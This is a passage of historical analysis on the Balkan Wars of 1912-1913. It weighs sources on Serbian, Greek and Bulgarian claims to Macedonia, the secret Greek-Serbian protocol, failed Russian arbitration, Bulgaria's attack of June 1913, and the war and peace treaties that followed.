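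Much of this evidence comes from Bulgarian clergy, who were not neutral. But the commission also had the text of the declaration and a statement from foreign doctors who had examined the acting head of the Bulgarian church in Skopje and found his account of being beaten by four soldiers "entirely probable".

Events in Veles are especially telling because Serbia had renounced the town unconditionally. In January 1913 Pašić instructed the army to treat the Bulgarian bishop there correctly, as the equal of a Serbian one. Within weeks the local administrator had forbidden the bishop to hold services, and later an officer took over his house for the army. Officials would have had little reason to do this if they expected to hand Veles to Bulgaria that summer. But Pašić's instruction suggests that in January the Serbian authorities there were going further than he wanted.

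### Who had done the work?

Each ally could argue that it had done more than its share. Gueshoff claims in *L'Alliance balkanique* that Bulgaria made greater sacrifices than all the other allies combined. The available figures differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Ally | Mobilised, first war (Kochovski) | Lost, first war (Kochovski) | Lost, both wars (1914-1918-online) |
|---|---|---|---|
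| Bulgaria | 350,000 | 83,000 | about 65,000 |
| Serbia | 175,000 | 31,000 | at least 36,000 |
| Greece | 90,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Montenegro | 90,000 | none given | 3,000 |

Montenegro was far too small to raise 90,000 soldiers. Kochovski's total of 295,000 for Bulgaria's three allies is correct only if Montenegro mobilised 30,000. Other counts are higher, with at least 230,000 men for Serbia and 125,000 for Greece. The difference matters for Greece because it had promised Bulgaria 120,000. Bulgaria itself called up close to 600,000, including militia and rear units.

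Kochovski's figure for Bulgarian losses in one war exceeds the other source's figure for two wars, probably because he includes the wounded. Bulgaria had roughly 14,000 killed, 19,000 dead of disease and 50,000 wounded in the first war, which adds up to his 83,000. His Greek figure is close to the number killed in action alone and leaves out more than 20,000 wounded, so his comparison makes the Greek contribution look smaller than it was. Gueshoff's claim still holds, at least for deaths, since about 33,000 Bulgarians died in the first war, against some 22,000 Serbs, Greeks and Montenegrins.

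It is harder to say which ally faced the stronger enemy. In October the Ottomans had more men in their western provinces, nearly 200,000, than in Thrace, but those troops had to cover everything from Scutari to Salonika, and the Greek navy kept reinforcements from reaching them. Over the whole war, Bulgaria fought the larger part of the Ottoman army.

Serbs drew a different conclusion from the same events. *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, a book that puts the Serbian case, argues that Bulgaria's larger share of the land was in return for a larger military effort. The convention set each ally's obligations, the book argues, and Bulgaria did not fully meet its own. It had sent only one division to the Vardar. When Bulgarians replied that the two staffs had agreed to this, Serbs said the agreement had been forced on them and did not bind them.

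Bulgaria had the better case under the wording of the agreements. The convention allowed such changes and left strategic operations and anything unforeseen to the two commanders-in-chief. The treaty did not make a state's share of land depend on its military effort. The Serbian complaint about pressure is still plausible, because Serbia gave way two days before mobilisation, when a refusal could have wrecked the joint war plan.

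The change of plan probably helped both countries against the Ottomans. Bulgaria kept the largest Ottoman force busy, which made Serbia's advance easier, and Serbia's victory protected Bulgaria's western flank. But Bulgaria lost more lives, and Serbia ended the war holding the land both wanted.

### Serbian guns at Adrianople

Bulgaria, Serbia and Montenegro signed an armistice with the Ottomans on 3 December. According to FHW, a Greek foundation's history site, Greece went on fighting in the Aegean and in Epirus, the region around Janina. The allies opened peace talks in London and demanded nearly all of Ottoman Europe, including Adrianople, which was still holding out. On 23 January 1913 the Young Turks seized power in Constantinople, mainly to avoid losing Adrianople, and a week later they denounced the armistice.

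Serbia sent two divisions and siege artillery to help Bulgaria take Adrianople, which was to go to Bulgaria. The convention did not mention a siege in Thrace. Bulgaria could argue that the Varna agreement had provided for moving troops to the Maritsa when they were not needed on the Vardar, and by then they plainly were not. But the generals had written that clause when they expected three Bulgarian divisions in Macedonia. Instead, Bulgaria had moved most of its promised troops away from Serbia's front and then received Serbian troops on its own front.

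The renewed fighting brought gains to Greece, which took Janina on 6 March, and to Bulgaria, when Adrianople fell on 26 March. Serbia had already occupied everything it wanted from the Ottomans, and the great powers were now making it give up part of that territory.

### Albania

Most Albanians had fought for the Ottomans because they expected the Balkan states to carve up their land. When the Ottoman armies collapsed, a group of Albanian notables declared independence on 28 November 1912, with support from Austria-Hungary and Italy. Neither power wanted Serbia on the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary had many Serbs among its own subjects, and according to Schurman, its settled policy was to keep Serbia small and weak. He credits the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Count Berchtold, with both the creation of Albania and Serbia's exclusion from the sea.

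The ambassadors of the six great powers met in London in December 1912 to make sure that any peace suited them. Austria-Hungary insisted that Serbia could not have a port, so Serbia had to give up the coast it had just conquered. Austria-Hungary also demanded Scutari for Albania and pressured Serbia into withdrawing the troops who had been helping the Montenegrins there. The Montenegrins stayed and took the town on 22 April 1913, but a fleet sent by the powers made them leave on 5 May.

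Serbia had lost its port, but its army still held the part of Macedonia it had renounced. Schurman writes that the loss of the Adriatic "threw her back toward the Aegean". 1914-1918-online also explains Serbia's determination to keep Macedonia as an attempt to compensate for that loss.

That is probably right, but Pašić, who had always cared more about Macedonia than about a port, might have tried to keep the uncontested zone anyway. Serbian claims certainly grew during the war. In November 1912 the leading Serbian geographer, Jovan Cvijić, published an article in English that drew the frontier close to the treaty line and left Prilep, Krushevo and the town of Ohrid to Bulgaria. According to the *Report of the Balkan Commission*, by the time a Serbian translation came out, the authorities found this frontier too modest and banned the translation. A second edition appeared without the passage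 on the frontier. Serbia was conquering Macedonia and losing Albania in the same months, so the timing cannot show which did more to raise its demands.

### The peace of London

The allies and the Ottomans signed the *Treaty of London* (1913) on 30 May. The sultan gave up all his territory in Europe west of a line from Enos on the Aegean to Midia on the Black Sea, except Albania. He ceded this land to "the Allied Sovereigns" together, and no article assigns any of it to a particular ally. He even ceded Crete to all four kings, although only Greece wanted it.

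The treaty did not say who would settle the question of Macedonia, although it did for almost every other open question. The six great powers would draw Albania's frontiers and decide who got the Aegean islands and Mount Athos. An international commission would trace the Enos–Midia line, and another, in Paris, would settle the financial questions.

Kochovski blames the powers for leaving the land undivided when the winners were certain to disagree. The powers could have pressed for a settlement, and they had shown at Scutari that they could enforce one. But leaving the land undivided also fit the 1912 plan, which gave Bulgaria and Serbia three months after the peace to divide it. Until they did, the soldiers in each Macedonian town kept governing it.

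## How did the quarrel become a war in the spring of 1913?

Serbia was claiming land beyond the treaty line before the first war began. On 28 September 1912, two days before the allies mobilised, Pašić sent Serbia's diplomats a circular about reforms in "Old Serbia", whose boundary he drew to include Prilep and Ohrid. Serbia had renounced both towns in March. A copy reached Gueshoff, who writes in *L'Alliance balkanique* that he protested at once. The circular makes it more likely that Pašić would have tried to keep part of the uncontested zone even if Serbia had got its port, though losing the port gave him a much better argument for doing so.

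Novaković, the former prime minister, tried out that argument in December, telling the Russian ambassador in Paris that if Serbia could not have a port, it would have to look for compensation beyond the treaty line. Sazonov answered that Russia would not support this, and that the allies should leave the division alone until they had made peace with the Ottomans. Without waiting for peace, Pašić spoke to the Bulgarian minister in Belgrade on 23 January 1913 about changing the frontier, and on 29 January he sent Gueshoff a formal request for compensation. The armistice was collapsing that week, and Bulgaria was about to need Serbian guns at Adrianople.

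Gueshoff refused to revise the treaty. Spalajković, who had delivered the request, replied that they would then have to go to the arbitrator. This reassured Gueshoff, who thought the treaty too clear to leave room for a real dispute. Sazonov seemed to be on his side, and in March he told Belgrade that its request contradicted Serbia's obligations. But Romania's minister in Belgrade reported on 20 March that, according to everyone he had asked, Serbian soldiers of every rank would rather die than leave Monastir.

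### Four rules for dividing the land

By the spring the allies were arguing from four different rules.

| Rule | Who argued for it | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty of 1912 | Bulgaria, against Serbia | Bulgaria gets Veles, Prilep, Monastir and Ohrid, and the tsar decides on the contested zone |
| Shares in proportion to troops and losses | Bulgaria, against Greece | Bulgaria gets roughly three-quarters of the people in the land the two were dividing |
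| Effective possession | Serbia and Greece | Serbia keeps those four towns and the contested zone, and Greece keeps Salonika |
| Balance among the allies | Serbia and Greece | Bulgaria's gains in Thrace count against its claims in Macedonia |

Bulgaria needed a second rule for dividing land with Greece because their treaty set no frontier. On 2 November 1912, six days before the Greek army entered Salonika, the Greek foreign minister, Lambros Koromilas, proposed a division. By Bulgarian estimates, it gave Greece land with two million inhabitants and Bulgaria land with 1.3 million. Gueshoff answered that, without an agreement, the two countries should divide the land in proportion to their forces and sacrifices, an idea he took from the French economist Paul Leroy-Beaulieu. He counted 563,000 Bulgarian soldiers and 215,000 Greek soldiers. On troop numbers alone, Bulgaria would have received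 about 2.4 million of the 3.3 million people. Counting losses as well would have raised its share slightly, since he put Bulgaria's at three or four times those of Greece.

Kochovski writes that the Bulgarian government also based its claims on nationality, and that Serbia and Greece replied with the ancient rule of conquerors, under which each keeps what its troops have taken. This fairly describes effective possession, but the same rule would have left Bulgaria nearly all of Thrace, so Serbia and Greece also argued for balance. King Peter of Serbia later made this argument to his soldiers in his war proclamation, complaining that Bulgaria was doubling its territory but would not let Serbia gain even half as much, and that it had coasts on two seas but would not give Serbia an outlet to one.

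None of the allies applied a rule consistently. Gueshoff held Serbia to the exact terms of a treaty that took no account of military effort, then asked Greece to divide the land according to effort. Pašić told the Russian minister Hartwig in May that the allies could agree once they had fairly assessed what each had done, which was close to the Bulgarian argument against Greece. When Serbia and Greece wrote down their frontiers, they included land that Bulgarian troops held.

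### Greece between two partners

During the winter Venizelos still hoped to settle with Bulgaria. He proposed a frontier to Daneff orally at the London peace talks, and when he visited Sofia on 6 February, Gueshoff asked him to put it in writing. The written proposal arrived late and asked for more than he had proposed in London. Gueshoff blames Koromilas, who in April also declined to receive a Bulgarian negotiator in Athens.

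The Greeks blamed Daneff. Gueshoff prints a private letter from London, dated 26 April, reporting a conversation with Ghenadius, the Greek minister there. Ghenadius said that Daneff had refused to settle the frontier with Venizelos when he had the chance. Both complaints may be justified, since each government had one man who wanted a quick agreement and others who expected to do better by waiting.

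The letter also contains a fairly modest Greek offer. Greece would give up Salonika only if it lost a war, but would make the city a free port and leave it unfortified. It wanted a frontier along the lakes at the base of the Chalcidice peninsula, far enough out to keep Salonika beyond the range of Bulgarian guns. If Bulgaria agreed to a complete settlement, Greece would stay out of the dispute over Monastir. Ghenadius said frankly that if Greece stood aside without a settlement, King Ferdinand might take Monastir from the Serbs and then turn on Greece for Salonika, and that if Greece had to fight, it preferred to have an ally.

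Gueshoff might have taken this offer. By his own account, he had told the Russian politician Pavel Miliukov in January that he was ready to cede Salonika. At a council under the king on 3 April, he also pressed for arbitration with Greece, but Bulgarian nationalists refused to consider it. On 19 April Nekljudov, still Russia's minister in Sofia, reported that people there spoke openly of beating Bulgaria's allies within days and taking Salonika and southern Macedonia.

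Greece had meanwhile been talking to Serbia for weeks. The Romanian minister in Belgrade heard on 8 March that the two countries were negotiating a defensive alliance, and he noticed that his Greek counterpart was spending several hours a day at the Serbian foreign ministry.

### The secret protocol

Koromilas and Mateja Bošković, the Serbian minister in Athens, recorded the understanding in the *Secret Protocol Between Greece And Serbia* (1913). It is dated 22 April, which is almost certainly old style and corresponds to 5 May. Theodore Ion, who translated the Greek government's papers on the alliance as *The Greco-Serbian Treaty of Alliance* (1918), notes that the documents use the Julian calendar. The later date also fits what diplomats were saying. Ghenadius denied on 26 April that any written agreement existed, and Pašić did the same on 2 May, though he added that Serbia might make one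 to defend itself against Bulgaria. Both men would have been lying or ill-informed if the protocol dated from 22 April in the new style, but 5 May is three days after Pašić's denial.

Under the protocol, Greece and Serbia promised to sign a treaty of friendship and defensive alliance within twenty days. They would help each other obtain a common frontier west of the Vardar, drawn "in principle on the basis of effective possession". The frontier would run south of Lake Ohrid, across Lake Prespa, and on to the Vardar about three kilometres south of Gevgelija. If Greece and Serbia shared a border there, Bulgaria could not have Monastir or Ohrid.

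Serbia and Greece then drew their frontiers with Bulgaria on the basis of effective possession and "the equilibrium between the three States". Serbia's line followed the Vardar north from Gevgelija, then turned up the Bregalnica to the old Bulgarian border. Pašić had asked for a frontier on the Bregalnica in 1911 but failed to get it. The Greek line passed south of Kilkis and north of Nigrita and reached the sea just east of the harbour of Eleutherai. That was well beyond the lakes Ghenadius had mentioned nine days earlier, so Greece could hope for more land with Serbia's help than it had been asking Bulgaria for.

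The two governments promised to support all these lines together in the coming negotiations. If Bulgaria disagreed and friendly talks failed, they reserved the right to jointly propose mediation or arbitration. If Bulgaria refused and then took "a menacing attitude" or tried to impose its claims by force, they would give each other military help, and neither would make peace separately. Greece also guaranteed Serbia fifty years of free trade through Salonika and along the railways from there to Skopje and Monastir. This partly made up for the lost Adriatic port and gave Serbia a reason to want Salonika in Greek hands.

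Kochovski describes the alliance as a pledge to go to war unless Bulgaria accepted effective possession. The protocol's wording was narrower, since the obligation began only if Bulgaria refused arbitration and also threatened or used force. But Bulgaria had half a million men under arms, so it could easily be seen as threatening force. The protocol was also hard to reconcile with Serbia's treaty of 1912, in which Serbia had agreed to let Russia decide its disputes with Bulgaria. Serbia now owed Greece support for a particular frontier whatever Russia decided.

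The final treaty took longer than twenty days. The negotiators signed a first military convention in May, but Serbia would not ratify it because it wanted Greece to take over Bulgaria's old promise of 200,000 men against an Austro-Hungarian attack. Greece hesitated, then agreed to a stronger commitment after its troops clashed with Bulgarians near Nigrita and Mount Pangaion. The two countries signed the alliance and a new convention at Salonika on 1 June. Each guaranteed the other's territory and promised to help with all available forces if Bulgaria attacked. Greece had also expanded its claim again, with its line now starting further north, at the Belasica mountains.

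### Two kinds of arbitration

Russia tried to keep both its clients in the League. On 24 April Sazonov correctly warned Sofia that if Bulgaria fought its allies, the treaty on which it based its rights in Macedonia would no longer hold. He added that Romania and the Ottomans threatened Bulgaria from behind, and that Russia would only look after its own interests. He advised Gueshoff to restrain the press and meet Pašić.

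Gueshoff replied two days later that Bulgaria was not the one preparing for war. The Bulgarian army was holding the Ottomans at Chataldzha and Gallipoli while Serbia and Greece massed troops against it, including the two Serbian divisions that had come back from Adrianople. He refused to meet Pašić, who only wanted to discuss revising the treaty, and asked Russia to settle the dispute under Article 4 of the secret appendix. On 30 April Sazonov invited both governments to confirm that they would settle it by the means laid down in the treaty and not by arms.

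Gueshoff and Pašić both agreed to Russian arbitration, but they disagreed about what Russia should decide. Gueshoff wanted Russia to rule that the treaty stood, so that the tsar would divide only the contested zone. Pašić wanted a "friendly revision" first, and would submit Serbia's "claims and interpretations" to Russia if that failed. He also wanted the four prime ministers to meet beforehand. He told Hartwig that a meeting would give the Serbian army moral satisfaction and preserve his ties with Greece. His terms put the uncontested zone in dispute, so by accepting them Bulgaria would have conceded the main point before the arbitrator had heard the case.

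Serbia again proposed a revision on 25 May, and Bulgaria rejected it. Two days later Sazonov complained that Serbia and Greece were playing "an evasive and dangerous game", assuring him of their peaceful intentions while preparing to fight Bulgaria together.

Delays in London added to the resentment. The peace treaty with the Ottomans had been ready since 2 May, but the Serbian and Greek delegates kept raising objections, and much of the Bulgarian army had to stay in Thrace until they signed. A Bulgarian delegate reported that they had asked the Ottoman ambassador to hold out, and had offered the Ottomans a better frontier in Thrace once Serbia and Greece were at war with Bulgaria. The delay is certain, but this claim needs caution because it rests on one hostile witness's account of a private conversation. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, finally told the delegates to sign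 or leave London, and they signed on 30 May.

Gueshoff resigned the same day. His letter to the king gave the polite reason that a new cabinet might be better placed to divide the conquests, but in his memoir he says that he wanted arbitration with both Serbia and Greece and that the king did not approve. He also thought the crisis called for a government of all parties, and he was sure that no other party would take responsibility for a second war once in office.

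Gueshoff met Pašić after all, on 1 June. He asked to publish the treaties so that the Serbian public would learn what their government had promised, but Pašić refused. They did not discuss revision. While they talked, Pašić's envoy was signing Serbia's alliance with Greece.

Nobody managed to form the broad government that Gueshoff had wanted, and Daneff took over with ministers from two parties, including Gueshoff's. On 8 June (or the 9th, according to Schurman), the tsar appealed to the kings of Bulgaria and Serbia, in the name of Slav solidarity, to let him decide their dispute. Sazonov planned to bring the four prime ministers to St Petersburg, but Bulgaria refused to attend unless Serbia first accepted arbitration without reservations. On 19 June, Sazonov told Hartwig that the Bulgarian army was increasingly demanding either immediate action or demobilisation, and that Sofia would not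 wait much longer. Hartwig reported that people in Belgrade thought Russia meant to make them accept every Bulgarian demand.

*The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe* describes rumours in Belgrade that the tsar had already decided for Bulgaria, and rumours in Sofia that his arbitration was a trap to give Serbia's claims more authority. The Bulgarians had a recent reason for distrust, because a conference in St Petersburg in May had required them to give Romania the town of Silistra.

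On 22 June the Bulgarian cabinet voted unanimously to send Daneff to St Petersburg and submit its disputes with both Serbia and Greece to arbitration. Its memorandum for the tsar is dated 25 June. But Russian diplomats thought its conditions read like an ultimatum, and Sazonov told Daneff to expect nothing more from Russia and to forget the agreements the two countries had made since 1902. Serbia had still not given a clear answer.

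The sources disagree about which side was blocking a settlement. Balcanicus, writing under a pseudonym for the Serbian side, says in *La Bulgarie* (1916) that St Petersburg noticed in April that the threat to the League came from Sofia. Gueshoff prints a series of Russian telegrams to show that it came from Belgrade and Athens. The telegrams are evidence of Serbian evasion, but Gueshoff selected them and shortened some. The one of 25 June opens, after an omission, with "We also blame Serbia", which suggests that Sazonov blamed Bulgaria in the omitted passage. Gueshoff also prints Nekljudov's telegram of 19 April, which reports that the Bulgarian headquarters was already taking every measure for a war against its allies.

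A settlement may have been closer at the end of June than at any time since January. According to *The reconstruction of South-Eastern Europe*, Hartwig argued on the last evening of peace that refusing the tsar's award would be "a criminal folly". The author passed his argument on to leading members of the Serbian opposition, who accepted it. Daneff was about to leave for St Petersburg, and on 30 June Sazonov still hoped to get a memorandum from Serbia.

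### The order to attack

On the night of 29–30 June the Bulgarian Fourth Army attacked the Serbs and the Second Army attacked the Greeks. The order came from King Ferdinand, the commander-in-chief, and his deputy, General Mihail Savov.

According to the Serbian account, Ferdinand ordered the attack. Gueshoff, writing while Ferdinand was still on the throne, blames "irresponsible" persons and declines to apportion the guilt. He contrasts them with "responsible" governments, meaning ministers who answered to a parliament. A king did not, so the wording points towards Ferdinand, though it also covers the generals. Ferdinand had already parted with a prime minister who insisted on arbitration. Kochovski reports that many years later Ferdinand called his own consent to the partition of Macedonia the League's "greatest flaw". It is hard to believe that Savov sent two armies into battle against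 the king's wishes, but what the two men told each other is much less certain.

At the end of May, Savov and Colonel Stefan Nerezov drafted a plan for a full war, meant to destroy the Serbian army quickly, before Romania or the Ottomans could step in. Two armies would invade Serbia across the old border and attack the Serbs in Macedonia from the north. The Fourth Army would first seize the Serbian forward positions, and the Second would secure its ground against the Greeks until reinforcements arrived. Fichev, the chief of staff, opposed a new war and thought the plan too weak at the decisive point. The high command never formally adopted it, so most army commanders did not know what they were supposed to do if war came.

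The attack of 29 June looks like the Macedonian part of this plan without the rest. The First and Third Armies, about 100,000 men on the Serbian border, did not join in, and neither did the Fifth, with 75,000. A general who wanted to destroy the Serbian army by surprise would hardly have left a third of his troops idle on the first day. On 1 July the Greek government told the Russian minister in Athens that Bulgaria was trying to create an accomplished fact and strengthen its rights of occupation by force. Serbia and Greece had been insisting that possession should decide the frontier, so taking a few more towns before the arbitration began would have improved Bulgaria's position under their own rule.

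A limited attack to improve Bulgaria's position is therefore the most likely explanation. Savov may still have expected a wider war to follow and been content to start one. His plan also began with seizing forward positions in Macedonia, so the first day of a general war might have looked much the same there. The orders don't settle the question, because they were unclear to the commanders. The Carnegie inquiry published them in 1914, and Gueshoff agrees with its verdict that they were "embarrassed and childish".

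The cabinet probably did not know of the order. On 30 June it told the army to stop, and Daneff begged Russia to get Belgrade and Athens to do the same. Gueshoff also produces a January 1915 certificate from the secretary of the council of ministers, stating that the minutes contain no decision to open hostilities. The certificate is more credible because a government hostile to Daneff's parties issued it, but it proves only that the ministers never recorded such a decision. If Sazonov knew in St Petersburg that the army was pressing for immediate action, ministers in Sofia must have known it too, and they had not brought the generals under control.

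Greece and Serbia responded differently at first. On 30 June Venizelos was still willing to agree to an armistice if Bulgaria officially declared the advance a misunderstanding. By the next day Greece had hardened its terms, requiring Bulgaria to disown the attack, withdraw to the agreed line between the two armies, and accept binding arbitration with Greece at the same time as with Serbia. Serbia refused outright. Hartwig reported that feelings in Belgrade were running too high for anyone to influence the government toward peace.

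Gueshoff thinks Serbia had already decided on war. King Peter's proclamation, dated 1 July, tells the soldiers that Bulgaria disputes their conquests, but it does not mention that Bulgaria had attacked them two nights before. A regimental commander had a copy the same day, with the date filled in by pen. Gueshoff concludes that the government had printed it before the attack, and he is probably right, because anyone drafting a call to arms afterward would have cited the attack as the best reason to fight. But Serbia had good reason to expect an attack, and could have prepared the proclamation in case one came. His similar charge against Greece is weaker. He says King Constantine set out for Salonika days earlier with a declaration of war in his pocket, but the Russian minister in Athens reported on 30 June that the king was leaving because of the Bulgarian attacks.

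On 4 July the Paris newspaper *Le Temps* judged, harshly but reasonably, that the Bulgarians seemed to have attacked first and that the Serbs had at once shown they wanted only an excuse to turn outpost clashes into a real war. By then the Greeks had also crushed the 1,200 Bulgarian soldiers stationed in Salonika.

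## Why did Bulgaria end up fighting five states, and who gained?

On the afternoon of 29 June, hours before Bulgaria attacked, General Savov sent his army commanders an order explaining why. According to Schurman's summary, the attacks would take place "without any official declaration of war". They were meant to get Bulgarian soldiers used to seeing their former allies as enemies, hurry the Russian government, make Serbia and Greece more conciliatory, and win some territory. Hurrying Russia only made sense if Savov still expected arbitration, which is further evidence that he meant the attack to be limited. Three weeks later, Serbian, Greek, Montenegrin, Romanian and Ottoman troops were all advancing into Bulgaria or land it had conquered.

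### A month of fighting

At first the Bulgarians took the railway station at Udovo and the town of Gevgelija, which cut the Serbs off from the Greeks. Then the cabinet ordered a halt. Savov obeyed, although Ferdinand wanted the attack to continue. The order confused the Bulgarian troops, some of whom had just won good positions. Bulgarian officers went over under flags of truce to explain that the fighting was a mistake, but the Serbs and Greeks kept shooting. By 1 July Putnik, the Serbian chief of staff, was counter-attacking, and by 8 July he had badly beaten the Bulgarian Fourth Army along the Bregalnica.

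The Greeks had about 120,000 men against 75,000 Bulgarians strung out between Lake Doiran and the port of Kavala. In the first days of July the Greeks stormed the trenches at Kilkis, losing some 8,700 men. The Bulgarians lost nearly 7,000, as well as 6,000 prisoners and 130 guns, and had to retreat up the Struma valley. It was Bulgaria's worst defeat of the war. The Greek navy then landed troops along the Aegean coast and by 25 July had cut Bulgaria off from the sea.

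The Bulgarian armies on the old Serbian border, which had sat idle on 29 June, attacked about a week later. They took the town of Knjaževac and threatened Pirot, and Putnik had to send two divisions north from Macedonia. But on 8 July the Bulgarian high command recalled the First Army to help stop the Greeks.

After that the front steadied near Bulgaria's old borders. On 18 and 19 July the Bulgarians threw back Serbian and Montenegrin assaults at Kalimantsi, on the upper Bregalnica. King Constantine wanted to march on Sofia. Venizelos objected that the Serbs had what they wanted and were leaving the rest of the war to the Greeks. The king went ahead. Using troops freed from the Serbian front, the Bulgarians attacked both flanks of his exhausted army in the Kresna gorge. Fighting continued there until an armistice took effect on 31 July.

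Bulgaria's war against its three former allies was fairly even. Serbia fielded 300,000 men against it, Greece about 120,000 and Montenegro 13,000. Bulgaria had 500,000 men on its rolls, though estimates for its five armies add up to only about 350,000. It had no troops to spare for the Romanians, who mobilised nearly 418,000 men, or for the Ottomans, who advanced with at least 200,000.

Romania mobilised on 5 July, while the fighting in Macedonia was still undecided, and declared war on 10 July, a week before the Serbian assaults failed at Kalimantsi. 1914-1918-online places the Romanian and Ottoman invasions a little later, just as the Bulgarian army was beginning to stabilise the situation.

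Civilians suffered on every front. Retreating Bulgarian troops and irregulars killed Greek townspeople at Doxato and burned much of Serres. Greek troops destroyed Kilkis and many Bulgarian villages, and Serbian units burned settlements around Vidin. Baron d'Estournelles de Constant, the French senator who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's inquiry, calls the second war "the more atrocious of the two" in his introduction to its *Report of the International Commission* (1914).

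### Romania and Montenegro

Romania had long wanted southern Dobruja, the north-eastern corner of Bulgaria between the Danube and the Black Sea. At the London peace talks it asked for compensation for having stayed neutral in the first war, and Daneff refused. The award of Silistra in May satisfied neither side, and Bulgaria had not yet handed the town over when the second war began.

Schurman, who discussed the crisis with the Romanian prime minister that June, gives two Romanian arguments. The first concerned the balance of power. Romania was larger and more populous than any of the Balkan allies, and it feared that Bulgaria would overtake it by annexing everything the Bulgarian army had occupied. The second concerned the Vlachs of Macedonia, who speak a language close to Romanian. Romania argued that if Greeks, Serbs and Bulgarians could claim land because their kin lived there, it could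 too. Macedonia was too far away to annex, so Romania would take its share from Bulgaria instead.

Romania's argument about the Vlachs looks like a pretext. Schurman puts their number at perhaps 100,000 and says most of them favoured Greece. Romania's fear of Bulgarian growth was a more serious motive. It had signed a military alliance with Austria-Hungary in February, yet it ignored Austro-Hungarian advice to leave Bulgaria alone.

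On 28 June Romania officially warned Bulgaria that it would not stay neutral in a new Balkan war. Schurman reports a convention in which Romania promised Greece and Serbia that it would intervene. Savov had assumed that neither Romania nor the Ottomans would dare attack a victorious Bulgaria.

About 80,000 Romanian troops occupied southern Dobruja, and on the night of 14–15 July a much larger army crossed the Danube. The Bulgarians did not resist. By 23 July Romanian cavalry had reached a suburb 11 kilometres from the centre of Sofia, and Romanian aircraft had flown over the city, the first time enemy planes had flown over any capital. The historian Richard Hall considers the crossing of the Danube the decisive military act of the war. He seems right, because by then the Bulgarians were holding off the Serbs and Greeks but could not have defended Sofia.

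Montenegro had no border with Bulgaria and no claim in Macedonia, but on 27 June it announced that it would side with Serbia if war came. Two days later, before the Bulgarian attack, Schurman saw some 15,000 Montenegrin soldiers camped in Skopje, though the division's official strength was a little under 13,000. Montenegro probably joined because it still had to divide the Sanjak of Novi Pazar with Serbia. Serbia gave it a favourable share, which the two countries confirmed in a treaty that November.

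### How the Ottomans got Adrianople back

In the first war Bulgaria besieged Adrianople for about five months and needed Serbian guns to take it. In July 1913 it had 4,000 men there, because it had moved most of its troops out of eastern Thrace to face the Serbs and Greeks.

The Ottomans still had an army because Bulgaria had never broken through at Chataldzha and the Treaty of London set no limit on the sultan's forces. The Young Turks had staged their January coup mainly to keep Adrianople, so they had a strong reason to use that army to retake the city from Bulgaria while Bulgarian troops were fighting elsewhere.

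On 12 July Ottoman troops reached the Enos–Midia line, the border the Ottomans had accepted six weeks earlier. They crossed it on 20 July, encouraged that the Romanians had met no resistance. The Bulgarians abandoned Adrianople, and the Ottomans advanced unopposed and entered the city on 23 July. Enver, a leader of the January coup, called himself its second conqueror, after the sultan who had taken it in the 1360s. On 25 July Ottoman cavalry captured Yambol, inside Bulgaria's pre-war borders. The Ottomans had almost no combat losses, but cholera killed about 4,000 of their men.

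By retaking Adrianople, the Ottomans broke the peace treaty that the great powers had pressed on both sides in London. Russia threatened to attack through the Caucasus and send its fleet to Constantinople, but it did neither. The powers had made the Montenegrins leave Scutari, but none of them used force to remove the Ottomans from Adrianople.

### Why they all turned on Bulgaria

Four of Bulgaria's five opponents wanted land that it held or claimed, and they had fewer reasons to fight each other. Serbia and Greece had already agreed on a common frontier, and Romania wanted nothing from either. The Ottomans had lost far more to Serbia and Greece than Adrianople, which Bulgaria held, and still disputed the Aegean islands with Greece. But Bulgarian territory separated them from Macedonia and the Greek navy controlled the sea, so eastern Thrace was the only lost province they could march into.

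Bulgaria also had the largest army in the League and would have made the largest gains. According to the legend of a map Schurman brought back from Belgrade, Bulgaria would gain more than 61,000 square miles if it got everything it was asking for, and Serbia less than 26,000. These figures must be in square kilometres, since all of Serbia covered fewer than 19,000 square miles before the war. The proportion worried the Serbs. The Greek minister in London had pointed out in April that if Bulgaria also beat Serbia, Greece would have to face Bulgaria alone.

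At the peace talks, General Fichev explained to Venizelos why Bulgaria deserved Kavala. Venizelos is said to have replied that before Bulgaria attacked, the Greeks had been afraid of it and had offered it Serres, Drama and Kavala, but that now they were the victors and would look after their own interests. Schurman independently reports that Venizelos had been ready to give up all three towns, at some political risk at home. The frontier in the secret Greek-Serbian protocol also left Kavala to Bulgaria.

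So Bulgaria's strength had given it some bargaining power, which it might have used to split its opponents. It could have accepted the Greek offer and dealt with Serbia alone, or given Romania a larger piece of Dobruja in the winter. Instead it agreed to cede southern Dobruja on 19 July, when Romanian troops were already there. Fichev had at least wanted to concentrate on Greece and stay on the defensive against Serbia, but Savov wanted to attack the Serbs first.

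Schurman blames Bulgarian overconfidence. He was in Sofia the week before the war, and senior officers assured him that their army would be in Belgrade eight days after war was declared. He also thinks the Bulgarians were so fixed on their treaty with Serbia that they forgot about everyone else. Schurman was the American envoy in Athens and admired Venizelos, so he was not a neutral judge of Bulgarian policy, but he concedes that Bulgaria had a strong legal case against Serbia. He criticizes it for also taking on the other states, against which it had no such case.

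The winners did not go on to fight each other. Serbia had stopped pressing its attack, and the Romanians halted outside Sofia after Ferdinand appealed to their king on 22 July. Romania had declared that it did not want to subjugate Bulgaria, and at the peace conference it argued for moderation and refused to let the Ottomans take part. The five states had no common plan for Bulgaria, and most of them stopped once they had what they wanted.

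### The treaties of Bucharest and Constantinople

Daneff resigned in mid-July, after Russia failed to help. His successor, Vasil Radoslavov, favoured Germany and Austria-Hungary. Delegates from Bulgaria and its four Christian opponents met in Bucharest at the end of July and signed a treaty on 10 August.

Bulgaria hoped for a border with Serbia on the Vardar, while Serbia wanted one on the Struma, much further east. Under pressure from Russia and Austria-Hungary, Serbia accepted the watershed between the two rivers. That still gave it the entire contested zone, as well as Veles, Prilep, Monastir and Ohrid. It also got Shtip and Kochani, in the part of Macedonia Bulgaria had held that spring. Greece got the largest share of Macedonia, including Salonika, Serres, Drama and Kavala. Russia and Austria-Hungary wanted Kavala to go to Bulgaria, but Germany and France supported Greece. Bulgaria kept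 the Struma valley down to the Belasica mountains, the town of Strumica, and a stretch of Aegean coast with one poor port, Dedeagach. It had to cede southern Dobruja to Romania and dismantle its fortresses near the new border.

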